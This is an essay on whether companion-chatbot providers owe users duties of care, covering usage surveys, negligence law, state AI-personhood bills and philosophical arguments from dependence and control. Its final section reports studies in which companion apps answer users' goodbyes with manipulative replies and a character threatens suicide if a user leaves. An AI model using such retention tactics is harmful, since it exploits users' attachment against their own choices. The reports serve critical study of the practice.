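# Duties of Care Grounded in Perceived Relationships with Companion Chatbots

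## Companion chatbots and the question of who owes their users care

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system designed or used for a continuing personal relationship. The user may treat it as a friend, a romantic partner or someone to confide in. Some products exist only for this purpose. Replika's website opens with the words "The AI companion who cares", and Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, once used the slogan "AI that feels alive", as Claypool recorded in *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen. Others, such as ChatGPT, are general assistants that some people use in the same way.

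Users grow attached to companion chatbots, and a few have died in circumstances that led their families to sue. Lawyers, legislators and philosophers have therefore begun to ask what chatbot companies owe their users. The usual models of duty don't fit well, because doctors, guardians and spouses owe duties based on a relationship with another person, while a chatbot user's relationship is with a computer program.

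### What makes it feel like a relationship

A companion chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. On its own, the model has no settled character and carries nothing over from one conversation to another. The provider, the company that offers the chatbot to users and controls how it behaves, adds both character and memory. In *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) write that providers typically add a persistent persona, a memory for personal details, expressions of affection and, in many products, messages that arrive before the user has written anything.

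Providers engineer each of these features. They create a persona by retraining the model or placing standing instructions before every conversation, so that the name and temperament stay the same. For memory, software stores what the user has mentioned, such as a sister's name or a hospital appointment, and feeds it back to the model later, so that the chatbot can ask how the appointment went. A companion can also express affection from its first message. Claypool describes an animated character in xAI's Grok chatbot whose opening message promised to take care of the user and called them "my favorite person". Providers can also set a companion to send the first message of the day, whereas most software waits for the user to begin.

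Users typically know that they are not talking to a person and still find the exchange meaningful, according to Fraser and colleagues, who trace the response to ordinary human reactions to language. One respondent to *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, said that AI does not care about them, "though it is good at making me feel like it does".

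General assistants share many of these features. People often come to a chatbot for practical help and only later rely on it for company. When OpenAI replaced one of ChatGPT's models in August 2025, users attached to the old one protested loudly enough that the company brought it back for paying customers. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report to Virginia's legislature from its Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), defines companion and general-purpose chatbots separately. It nevertheless concludes that the distinction is not meaningful for policy, because the risks come from the underlying technology and design features, regardless of the product's label.

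That seems right about risk but less obviously right about duty. A company that advertises its chatbot as a friend invites a kind of reliance that a company selling a homework helper may not, even if some users become equally attached to both.

### How many people use them

Estimates of companion chatbot use range from 4 percent of American adults to 72 percent of American teenagers. Teenagers use companions more, but a good part of the gap comes from differences in what the surveys counted.

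Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026 and found that 49 percent use chatbots, about half of them daily. Asked the narrow question of whether they ever use one for companionship, only 4 percent said yes, while 10 percent said they use one for emotional support or advice, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that 7 percent of adults under 30 use chatbots for companionship and 20 percent for emotional support, compared with 2 percent and 4 percent of people aged 50 to 64.

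Elon's May 2026 survey found a much larger share, 27 percent of adult internet users. But it counted anyone who had used a language model in the previous six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Of these 1,000 "companion users", 66 percent had used AI to entertain themselves, 20 percent for companionship when lonely and 9 percent for romantic chat, according to the full tables for *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026). The 20 percent who sought companionship make up a little over 5 percent of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's figure for the same question.

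It is harder to say how many of these people feel they have a relationship, because the answer depends on how the question is worded. When asked whether they consider AI a friend, 31 percent of Elon's group said yes. When offered a choice of descriptions, only 17 percent picked "somewhat like a friend or confidante", while 45 percent called it just a tool. The 17 and 31 percent figures correspond to roughly one in twenty and one in twelve adult internet users. About a quarter of the group said they would miss talking to AI about personal matters "a lot".

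They mostly use general-purpose chatbots rather than companion apps. ChatGPT was the main chatbot for 54 percent of Elon's group, Google's Gemini for 27 percent, and Character.AI for 1 percent. Companion apps seem to have fewer but more absorbed users. Claypool cites average daily use of up to 93 minutes on Character.AI. Claypool also cites a count by the analytics firm Appfigures of at least 337 companion products earning revenue worldwide, more than a third of them new in 2025.

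The best-known figures for teenagers come from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children and media. It found that 72 percent had used an AI companion at least once and 52 percent did so a few times a month or more. The question covered ChatGPT and Claude when teenagers used them as companions, and the 72 percent probably includes many who were only curious. Pew again asked a narrower question and got lower figures. *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) reports Pew's finding that 16 percent of US teenagers use AI for casual conversation and 12 percent for emotional support or advice.

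Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of those who use AI, 37 percent had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. A quarter of that group, or about 8 percent of all the children surveyed, said they sometimes feel it understands them better than most people do. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, including the United States, and 33 percent said they had used AI as a companion. Almost half of the Australians among them rated the relationship "high quality", compared with 12 percent of the Poles, according to *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026).

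Strongly attached users are a minority in all these surveys, but 5% of online adults in the United States is still more than ten million people.

### Who owes what to whom

Every conversation with a companion involves a user, an AI system and a provider, and every duty at issue here falls on the provider. The AI system lacks legal personhood, the status of holding legal rights and duties in one's own name, so it cannot own money, pay compensation or answer a lawsuit. The provider can do all of these, and it also chose the persona, the memory, the price and the timing of messages. A company that rents a model from another firm and gives it a name and a personality is still the provider of the resulting companion.

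When one party carelessly injures another, the usual route to compensation is negligence, a branch of civil law. The injured person has to prove four things:

- Duty: the defendant had a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm to the claimant. In American courts the judge generally decides whether one existed.
- Breach: the defendant did less than a reasonable person in its position would have done. Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test for this in 1947. If B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss, then leaving the precaution out is careless when B < P × L.
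- Causation: the harm would not have happened without the breach, and it is near enough to the risk that made the conduct careless for the law to hold the defendant responsible.
- Harm: the claimant suffered an injury of a kind the law compensates. Physical injury qualifies easily. Distress alone, or the loss of money alone, qualifies only in limited situations.

A claim that lacks any one of these elements fails, however badly the defendant behaved. Foreseeability is probably not hard to prove against a large provider. Fraser and colleagues calculated from OpenAI's own figures that ChatGPT handles more than a million conversations a week involving suicidal thoughts or intent. A company that knows this cannot easily claim that it did not foresee such messages. It can still dispute that it had a duty to take any particular action in response to one, or that a different reply would have changed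 the outcome.

Negligence also covers only part of what people mean when they say a provider "owes" its users something. A duty of care requires the provider to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm to the user. A duty of loyalty, which lawyers call a fiduciary duty, requires it to act in the user's interests even when they conflict with its own. A duty not to exploit trust forbids it to use the user's dependence to obtain a purchase or gift, and a court may cancel a deal obtained through such undue influence. A provider could meet the first duty and breach the others, for instance by responding properly to every mention of suicide while timing its sales offers to the hours when users are loneliest.

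The central question is whether a user's relationship with a chatbot can ground any of these duties if we assume the chatbot is not a person. On that assumption, the chatbot does not care about the user, miss her or keep promises to her. She still has a perceived relationship, meaning a bond she experiences as a relationship, and a company cultivates that bond and earns money from it. Companies owe their customers some protection even without a bond. A kettle manufacturer, for example, must make its kettles reasonably safe and must not lie about them. The issue is therefore what the bond adds to this protection, and whether it adds anything for a user who knows she is talking to a machine.

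Scholars disagree about how to classify companion chatbots. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions* surveys proposals to treat them as consumer products, online platforms, medical tools, relationship-like technologies or agents acting for their users. The relationship itself matters in only some of these proposals. In one of them, the family-law scholar Clare Huntington argues that regulation has to account for the way users experience companions as relationships and become vulnerable through their attachment. Fraser and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, but their concern is the power that providers gain over users' emotional lives. They want a general, open-ended duty of care because rules against specific harms don't reduce that power.

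### Ana, an invented case

Ana is a hypothetical user whose situation is a useful test. She is 58 and widowed. For 14 months she has talked to a companion chatbot for two hours a day, about 850 hours in total, and she pays the provider $20 a month. She knows that the chatbot is software, but it has told her that it would miss her.

A companion chatbot offers a user a lifetime plan for $300 on an evening when she is feeling bad, and she buys it. One night she tells the chatbot that she wants to die. Later the provider changes the chatbot's personality overnight.

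Ana is an unusual user. By Pew's figures, only about 2% of Americans her age use a chatbot for companionship. A lonely 15-year-old would be a more representative case but a much easier one, because almost everyone accepts that companies owe children special protection. Ana is a competent adult, and nobody has misled her about what the chatbot is. If the provider owes her more than it owes any other customer, the reason must be her relationship with the chatbot.

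The $300 equals 15 months of her subscription, so the plan saves her money only if she keeps using the chatbot, and the provider keeps running it, for longer than that. A gym could make a similar offer, but not in the voice of the companion she confides in, on an evening when she may just have told it how bad things were. The case leaves open how the chatbot replied to her message about dying, because people disagree about what a reasonable reply would be and whether the provider must also alert someone outside the conversation.

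The change of personality is the hardest of the three to put into legal terms. Ana complains that her chatbot is no longer the one she knew, but the provider altered software it owns, and she still has a working chatbot on the plan she paid for.

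## Why a felt relationship might create duties

The provider that changed Ana's chatbot can answer that it altered its own software and broke no promise. The ethical argument that it owes her something anyway runs as follows:

1. The user depends on the companion for something that matters to her, such as comfort or someone to talk to at night.
2. The provider invites that dependence, controls the thing she depends on and earns money from it.
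3. Whoever invites, controls and profits from another person's dependence owes that person care.
4. So the provider owes the user care.

"Care" here means the same as in a legal duty of care, but this duty is moral, and a court would not necessarily enforce it.

None of the premises is about the chatbot's mind. To check this, suppose a company sells a messaging service in which human writers work in shifts to play a character called Sam, using a script and a file of notes on each customer. A customer who has written to Sam every night for a year may depend on Sam as much as Ana depends on her chatbot. The company can rewrite the script or assign a new writer without asking her. The writers are conscious, and some may care about her, but the company's own duty comes from what it sells and controls, so it would be the same if software replaced the writers.

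Premise 1 is true of some users but not of many others. Premise 2 describes how companion products work. Most of the philosophical disagreement concerns premise 3.

### Why dependence might create a duty

People usually explain special duties by pointing to a voluntary act, such as a borrower's promise or a doctor's decision to take on a patient. In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the political philosopher Robert Goodin argued that this explanation misses many duties, such as those of grown children toward frail parents. On his account, all these cases involve vulnerability. When one person's interests depend heavily on another's choices, the second person has a special responsibility to protect those interests, and the responsibility grows with the difference those choices can make. If he is right, the provider may still owe Ana a special duty even though it never promised her anything.

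If vulnerability alone created duties, though, it would create too many. Someone who turns down a marriage proposal may hurt the suitor more than anyone else could, and owes the suitor tact but has no duty to marry them. Premise 3 is narrower because it also requires invitation and profit. If the same person had encouraged the suitor for months to keep receiving presents, most of us would think they owed the suitor more.

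Goodin also described a dependency as open to exploitation when power is unequal, the weaker party needs what the relationship supplies and cannot get it elsewhere, and the stronger party can give or withhold it at will. Ana's provider has the power and the discretion. It is arguable whether she needs the chatbot. She could find another one, since hundreds of companion products are on sale, but no competitor has her 14 months of conversations.

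*Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (Lange, 2026) defends a similar premise by appealing to reliance. It borrows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's principle that if A intentionally leads B to form expectations that A knows B will rely on, A takes on obligations regarding those expectations. A financial adviser who spends months winning a client's trust, until she talks to him about her fears and her family, can't then say that he never formally promised anything. If his firm wrote the scripts, the follow-up schedule and the techniques for building intimacy, knows that they produce reliance, and profits from the result, the firm has obligations of its own. A chatbot provider is in the firm's position, but its responsibility is more direct, because a human adviser can depart from the firm's methods while a chatbot operates only within limits that the provider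 sets.

Lange adds that a doctor meets a patient who is already ill, whereas a companion's provider helps to create the vulnerability it then manages. This is only partly true of Ana. The provider created her attachment to one particular product, which it can change or withdraw, but it didn't make her a widow, and she may have been lonely long before she subscribed.

### Feeling, cultivation and control

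The user's feeling, the provider's cultivation of that feeling, or the provider's control over the chatbot could each trigger the duty. Most real cases involve all three, so it helps to compare people for whom only one or two are present.

| Person | Who encourages the bond | Who controls the other side | Believes a mind is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fan devoted to a celebrity | Only the fan | The celebrity | Yes, correctly |
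| A user who builds a partner out of a plain assistant | Mainly the user | The provider | No |
| A user convinced that her companion is conscious | The provider | The provider | Yes |
| Ana | The provider | The provider | No |

The fan may feel more than any of the others, but the celebrity owes the fan nothing on that account. If feeling were enough, anyone could place a stranger under an obligation by becoming attached to them. But if the celebrity starts selling personal voice messages that tell this fan how much they mean to each other, and the fan spends the rent on them, the celebrity plausibly does have a duty. The fan's feelings are the same as before, so the duty arises because the celebrity has cultivated them.

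The second case is real. Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026), in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, discuss Ayrin, a 28-year-old woman who customized ChatGPT to act as her boyfriend, Leo. She specified his temperament and told him her fantasies. Even here, the user didn't create the whole character, because the chatbot added details, including two other lovers. OpenAI hadn't designed Leo, but it could alter or remove him at any time.

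Lange thinks a provider in this position has a weaker version of the same duty. If it can foresee that people will use a general assistant as a companion and does nothing to redirect them, it engages in "constructive cultivation". It must then either design the assistant to disengage from such use or accept the obligations that come with permitting it. The diagnosis seems right, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both publicly acknowledged that people use their assistants this way. Disengaging is more worrying, because a user who already depends on Leo would experience it as abandonment. It is probably a good option only early on.

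A company may also lack control over the companion. If a user runs one on her own computer, no company can change its personality or use it to sell her something. The firm that trained it to be affectionate did cultivate her attachment, but its position is now closer to that of a manufacturer or an author. The firm should have taken care before release, since it can do little afterward.

If a provider encourages a user to believe, without good grounds, that her companion is conscious, it wrongs her by misleading her, whether or not she comes to depend on the product. If someone later persuades her that she was mistaken, she is no longer deceived, but she may be just as dependent as before.

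Ana was never deceived, so deception can't explain what the provider owes her. Other users also know that their chatbot isn't a person. Ayrin said that she doesn't believe Leo is real, but that "the effects that he has on my life are real", and Voinea and colleagues quote another user who compared her chatbot relationship to reading romance novels. Telling such users that they are talking to a machine gives them no new information.

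The user's feelings therefore matter mainly because they determine how badly she can be hurt. A provider that cultivated those feelings is responsible for protecting her from that hurt. The provider's control over the chatbot gives it the means to do so, and can support a weaker duty even when the user did most of the cultivating herself.

### Adult choice and paternalism

An obvious objection is that the company owes Ana nothing beyond a working app, because she is an adult who chose the product, knows what it is, and can cancel tomorrow.

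Part of the answer is that in her first month she chose only to try some software, and the dependence came later. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, call such weaknesses "emergent vulnerabilities" because they arise through use and nobody can fully specify them in advance. By month 14, cancelling also means losing the thing she talks to every night.

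The people who run an activity must take care even when participants choose to join it. An adult who pays to swim in a pool accepts that she may get cold or swallow some water, but the owner must still keep the water clean.

The objection does limit what the duty can require. Teo and colleagues point out that most documented interactions with companion chatbots are harmless, and that people can exercise their autonomy through them by seeking connection or working out who they are. Ana may have thought about her evenings and decided that the chatbot improves them. A provider that cut her off after an hour "for her own good" would override a reasonable decision about her own life, which is what people usually mean by paternalism.

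But many possible duties restrict only the provider. Forbidding the provider to time sales offers to Ana's worst evenings takes away nothing she wants. Other measures come closer to restricting the user. Voinea and colleagues suggest letting users see how long they spend with a chatbot, which is hard to object to. They also suggest limiting memory and personalization and removing first-person language, which may be sensible for a child. These changes would remove most of what Ana pays for, though, and the case for making them without asking her is weak unless there is good evidence that these features are harming her.

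Her message about wanting to die is different. Most people accept that a friend who hears this may intervene even if she doesn't welcome it, and it would be strange to hold a company to a lower standard because its customer values her independence.

### Lange on the power to rewrite a relationship

A duty of care would cover the night Ana said she wanted to die, and perhaps the sale. It less clearly covers the change of personality, and Lange's argument adds most there. Lange asks who controls the relationship and from where, while philosophers have mainly asked whether a chatbot has the qualities that a friend needs.

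Friends expect commitment from each other, confide in each other and try to make up after a quarrel. On Lange's account, these norms presuppose three conditions:

- **Independence:** what each party contributes comes from within the interaction, and not from an outsider's specifications.
- **Non-Control:** no outsider has the discretion to determine or alter how either party responds.
- **Non-Substitutability:** no outsider can replace, rebuild or discontinue either party while the interaction formally continues.

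The conditions are necessary for the kind of relationship that the norms assume, but meeting them doesn't make two people friends. They are not very demanding. A barista who chats with customers meets them, since the manager sets the hours and the menu but not the barista's manner.

A companion chatbot meets none of the three conditions. The provider sets its tone, limits and style, and the chatbot generates replies within them. Ana may have chosen its name and temperament, but only from what the provider allows, and the provider can change either. The provider can also put a new model behind the same name and chat history, in which case, Lange writes, the record continues without the original participant.

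Lange compares this with parents who hire a nanny. They can set the nanny's duties or dismiss her, but if they dislike her temperament, they have to find someone else. A chatbot's provider can rewrite its temperament. Lange calls this "constitutive control", the combined power to determine how something responds, to alter it without its consent or resistance, and to end it. The company behind Sam comes close to having this control, though its writers could refuse a script.

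From this Lange derives the paper's central idea, *unilateral relationship revision power*. A provider has this power when it can change how the AI interacts while remaining outside the interaction, where the user cannot hold it to account. Lange illustrates this with Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano hides under a balcony and feeds Christian the words that win Roxane. Lange thinks disclosure wouldn't solve the problem, because even if Roxane knew whose words they were, she would still be talking to Christian, who didn't write them.

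Lange claims that it is *pro tanto* wrong to cultivate the norms of a personal relationship while keeping this power, meaning that there is a weighty reason against doing so which other reasons can outweigh. The power is not wrong in itself, and game developers have it over their characters. The argument from reliance is half of the case for Lange's claim. For the other half, Lange returns to the advisory firm and supposes that it now pays fair compensation, gives notice of changes and honors every contract, but still trains advisers to build deep personal reliance and reassigns them when it likes. Lange thinks that something is still wrong, because the firm encourages expectations that its structure cannot sustain. If so, a companion provider can wrong its users even if it never releases a harmful update.

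Lange draws three consequences, and Ana's case contains all of them.

*Normative hollowing* means that the interaction elicits commitment but binds nobody in it. A friend who says she would miss Ana commits herself a little, and Ana can complain if the friend then disappears. If the chatbot says the same thing, nobody in the conversation has taken on any obligation.

*Displaced vulnerability* means that the party with power over what the user has revealed doesn't answer to her within the interaction. A friend who heard that Ana wanted to die would see her distress, would probably have confided in Ana too, and would have to face her afterward. The provider decides how the chatbot responds and what happens to the record, but it is under none of those pressures, even if it has the logs.

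*Structural irreconcilability* means nobody inside the interaction can repair a breach. After the overnight change, the chatbot can generate an apology, but it didn't make the change. The provider can apologize publicly or restore the old personality, as users wanted after Replika's 2023 update, but Lange counts that as another product decision.

Lange describes the user's expectations as "warranted", but Ana knows that companies update software. Lange answers that providers design companions so that this knowledge doesn't govern how users engage with them. That is a good reason to hold the provider responsible for Ana's disappointment, but it doesn't quite show that she was entitled to the same personality forever.

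The other doubt is whether answerability has to exist within the interaction. Patients complain to a hospital about a nurse, and parents to a school about a teacher, and nobody thinks those relationships are corrupt because the institution sits outside them. If Ana had an effective way to challenge the provider, much of the problem would go away, even though the chatbot could never be answerable for anything. Lange accepts external safeguards as partial substitutes, so the disagreement is over how much of the problem they leave unsolved. Neither doubt defeats the argument from reliance, which is enough to support a duty of care.

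### Whether a one-sided bond counts

A skeptic may say that talk of a relationship is confused here, because a relationship needs two parties and Ana's has one. Samuel Scheffler's essay *Relationships and Responsibilities* (1997) helps show what is right about this objection. Scheffler held that relationships are themselves sources of responsibility, and that not all of these responsibilities come down to promises or other voluntary acts. To value a friendship for its own sake is partly to see the friend's needs as claims on you. But the responsibilities depend on the participants having good reason to value the relationship, so one person's intense feeling isn't enough.

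Scheffler's view seems to support the skeptic. The chatbot, by assumption, values nothing and cannot have responsibilities, and Ana's connection to the provider is a subscription. The view therefore gives no reason to think the company owes her what a friend would.

But the argument from dependence doesn't require that conclusion. A patient under anesthetic has no relationship of Scheffler's kind with the firm that services the ventilator, and the firm still owes the patient care. The skeptic's point does limit the duty. The provider need not love Ana or be loyal to her as a friend would, but it must be careful with a dependence it encouraged.

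### Novels, films and games

People also weep over novels, and we don't usually think novelists owe them care. Voinea and colleagues take this comparison seriously because they think chatbots are a kind of fiction. They build on Kendall Walton's theory that readers play a game of make-believe with the text as a prop. A viewer can feel afraid of the snakes in a film without believing there are any snakes. Similarly, a chatbot user can feel loved without believing anything false. This fits Ana's case well.

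Fiction can also do harm. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, suicides among young men reportedly rose. Goethe couldn't foresee how each reader would take the book, and he couldn't alter the copies already sold. Voinea and colleagues argue that creators are responsible for harm that a reasonably prudent person could foresee and take steps to prevent. By that standard, most novelists are responsible for little. Developers of online games are responsible for more, since they can watch how people play and issue updates. Chatbot providers can monitor individual conversations and intervene as they happen. A chatbot's fiction also adapts to each user and has no set ending.

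Their second reason is that providers make the fiction "leaky". The interface looks like the one people use to text their friends, and the chatbot remembers the user's life and says that it missed her. This argument is strong for children and for anyone who loses track of what is real, but weaker for Ana, who hasn't. In her case the provider's responsibility has to rest on monitoring and control, but a company that reads her confidences to protect her also gains more power over her.

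Lange distinguishes companion chatbots from fiction by their sustained two-way engagement with users. This does seem to separate them from most fiction, though some online games must come close. A television writer who kills off a loved character also has complete control over that character, and may well have cultivated the audience's devotion, but the character never talked with individual viewers, as a companion does when it asks a user how her hospital appointment went.

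### Duties to the user and the status of the machine

Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel also put relationships first, arguing that an entity's moral status depends on how people relate to it, and not simply on inner properties such as consciousness. On their view, Ana's attachment might be a reason to give the *chatbot* moral consideration. The argument from dependence is about a different question, what the company owes *Ana*, and a person can accept either view and reject the other. Lange adds that relational accounts are incomplete if they ignore the provider's power over the relation. Such accounts might otherwise let a company raise or lower a machine's moral status with a software update.

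American legislators have been separating the two questions. By June 2026, at least nine state legislatures had introduced or passed measures denying that AI systems can have consciousness, legal personhood or moral status, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Idaho, North Dakota and Utah were the first to pass them. Tennessee followed in April 2026, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, and its sponsors' announcement, Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), mentions deaths linked to AI companions. In Oklahoma, Representative Cody Maynard complained of people trying to marry their AI companions and said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. The comparison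 is apt because a manufacturer is liable if a defective hammer's head flies off, even though the hammer has no rights.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* is the most detailed proposal of this kind. It would classify AI systems as "nonsentient entities" for all legal purposes. They could not be persons, spouses, company directors or property owners. The bill would also put duties on their "owners", a term that includes any company that creates, controls, deploys or operates an AI system. Owners would have to maintain proper oversight of any system that could reasonably affect human welfare, and failing to guard against foreseeable risks could count as negligence. Calling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" would not excuse them.

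The sponsor of Ohio's bill to ban AI personhood, Representative Thaddeus Claggett, wanted to rule out "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a legal defense, according to Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). If the machine can't be responsible, someone else has to be. Recognizing chatbots as persons might make it easier for a company to shift the blame.

Ana's position would still have been complicated under the bill, because it assigns responsibility for harm to "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI", and Ana is a user who employed one. A provider could therefore argue that she was responsible for the harm herself. The company can still have duties if the machine is denied personhood, but that denial doesn't settle how to divide responsibility between the company and the person it harmed.

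HB 469 has not advanced beyond committee so far. The bill's official page, the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469*, lists three committee hearings, the last on November 13, 2025. Ford (2026) reports in *Ohio AI regulations likely to stall as lawmakers approach December deadline* that a year later eight AI bills were in the same committee and the state was unlikely to pass major AI rules before the end of 2026.

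Idaho has enacted laws that deny chatbots personhood and hold their operators responsible for children's attachment to them. Its 2022 statute, Idaho Code's *Section 5-346* (2023), denies personhood to AI, animals and inanimate objects, and expressly preserves it for corporations. From July 2027, the Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* will require chatbot operators to tell minors that they are talking to AI. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, operators will also have to prevent their chatbots from claiming sentience to minors or fostering emotional dependence in them.

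## What studies show about attachment and the design that encourages it

Idaho's new law treats emotional dependence and claims of sentience as separate problems. The research supports separating them, because people become attached to chatbots they know are software. If attachment depended on a mistaken belief that the chatbot has a mind, a provider could end most of the dependence, and with it most of its duty, by correcting that belief.

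### Attachment without belief in a mind

The cleanest test is an experiment in which researchers told some participants that their partner was human and others that it was an AI. For *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) recruited 492 university students in Germany. Each student spent 15 minutes answering questions by text and reading a partner's prewritten answers to the same questions. Some of these answers came from real people and others from PaLM 2, a Google language model writing as invented students. In the part of the research that tested labels, the questions were personal, and the researchers assigned the "human" and "AI" labels regardless of who had written the answers.

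Participants who believed they had an AI partner still felt closer to it by the end, but their closeness ratings rose less, by about 1.0 point compared with 1.2 points for those who believed they had a human partner. The rise was the same whether an AI or a person had actually written the answers. The study only shows how closeness begins, and the researchers excluded anyone with mental health problems.

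Evidence on longer relationships comes mostly from users' own accounts. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots. One man said that he and his companion both know she is virtual, "but I still feel that she exists". An interviewee in *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) described scolding a companion for making promises it couldn't keep. According to *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026), Smith, Bradbury and Karney call this state "dual consciousness", in which the user knows that the chatbot cannot care but feels connected to it anyway.

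In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) found the same attitude in 1,506 top-ranked posts from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. The forum's moderators ban discussion of whether AI is sentient because it distracts from the relationships. One member regularly asks a companion about the code behind its answers and says this openness made their feelings for it stronger.

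Some attached users think their chatbot may have a mind. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees concluded from her companion's assurances that he "probably really did love me". *'My Dataset of Love'* (2025), a preliminary study, reports that people in intimate relationships with AI are more likely than average users to believe that it thinks independently. Believing that a chatbot has a mind may well deepen attachment, but people can become attached without believing this.

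### Warmer models and stronger attachment

The best evidence that design causes attachment comes from a British trial. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made one language model more or less friendly. They identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with "relationship-seeking" behavior, such as simulating emotion, claiming to have had experiences and showing an interest in the user. They then added this pattern, multiplied by a number, λ, to the model's activity. The model behaved normally at λ = 0, and was warmest at +1 and coldest at −1. Users can't easily talk the model out of this change, whereas they might talk it out of following a written instruction.

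The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 adults, chosen to match the UK census, to one of five versions of the chatbot. Participants talked to their version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. On 100-point scales, people with the warm versions felt 10 points more understood than people with the cold ones, and 6 points sadder when conversations ended.

The appeal of warmth faded with repeated use. Participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Meanwhile, sadness at parting increased, mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking", a pattern also seen in addiction. About 23 percent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Getting a warm version instead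 of a cold one raised the share who showed this pattern by an estimated 4 percentage points, or one extra person in every 23. When the conversations were also about emotional topics, the estimated increase was about 9 points, or one extra person in every 11.

Attachment peaked at around λ = 0.5, and the warmest version put people off. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 sits at about 0.28, so ordinary assistants are already more than halfway to the peak. Access to earlier conversations made little difference. This is surprising because several of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees said that being remembered drew them in, but a month of short chats may not have given the model much to remember.

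After a month, people who had used the warm versions also scored about 5 points higher on questions about whether AI really is conscious, although most participants still thought it isn't. A provider that relies on users knowing the truth may therefore be weakening that knowledge with a warm design.

These effects are modest, mostly self-reported, and come from people who hadn't sought out a companion. The study also included a behavioral measure: at the end, participants could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye. 44 percent did, but on average the warm versions didn't prompt more goodbyes than the cold ones.

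### Leaving a conversation

A provider can also influence what happens when a user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) audited six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. The researchers judged whether each reply to the goodbye used emotional manipulation to prolong the chat.

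Across five of the apps, an average of 37.4 percent of replies to users' goodbyes were manipulative. PolyBuzz had the highest rate at 59 percent, followed by Talkie at 57, Replika at 31, Character.AI at 26.5 and Chai at 13.5. The average excludes the sixth app, Flourish, a wellness companion from a public benefit corporation. Flourish produced no manipulative replies, which shows that a companion can be built to let users leave without manipulating them.

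The audit can't show why the other apps respond as they do. A provider may have instructed its model to retain users, trained it to produce long sessions, or left in place behavior the model learned from romantic fiction. Not knowing the cause is only a limited problem for a duty of care, because any provider could run the same test on its own product.

To test whether the replies work, the team had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot built for the study and then say goodbye. Each participant received one of six replies at random and could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

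| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary friendly farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| A role-played grab of the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A complaint that it never got an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| A protest that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
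| A plea that it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer than the friendly one. Enjoyment didn't explain the difference. The hint about one more thing kept people by making them curious, while the others made some people angry enough to write back. In the 250 continued conversations the researchers read, three-quarters of the participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43 percent answered politely, as if to spare the chatbot's feelings.

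In a further experiment with 1,160 people, which tested only the hint, it worked as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15, so it evidently doesn't need an established bond. In the final experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and judged the company behind it. The plea and the grab made them much more inclined to quit the app and to hold the company liable. The hint, which had kept people longest, didn't measurably harm the company's reputation, so a provider can't count on customers to complain about its most effective tactic.

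The delays were still short, and everyone in the experiments had only just started using the chatbot. Chen and Hiniker interviewed people whose relationships with chatbots had lasted from a month to two years, on companion apps and on general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most participants also shared excerpts from their chat logs.

One interviewee tried to break up with a Character.AI character that had become possessive, and it replied that it would kill itself if she left. She knew it wasn't a real person, but the message frightened her so much that she is now afraid to try another AI relationship. A different user had based the character on a mentally ill figure from a book, so the provider didn't write this part of its personality, although it did control what its characters could say. A second interviewee's companion would angrily "block" her during arguments. Her attempts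 to win him back used up her free daily messages, and she had to pay for more. A third interviewee had decided to delete Replika after an exam, but the companion's farewell made her hesitate.

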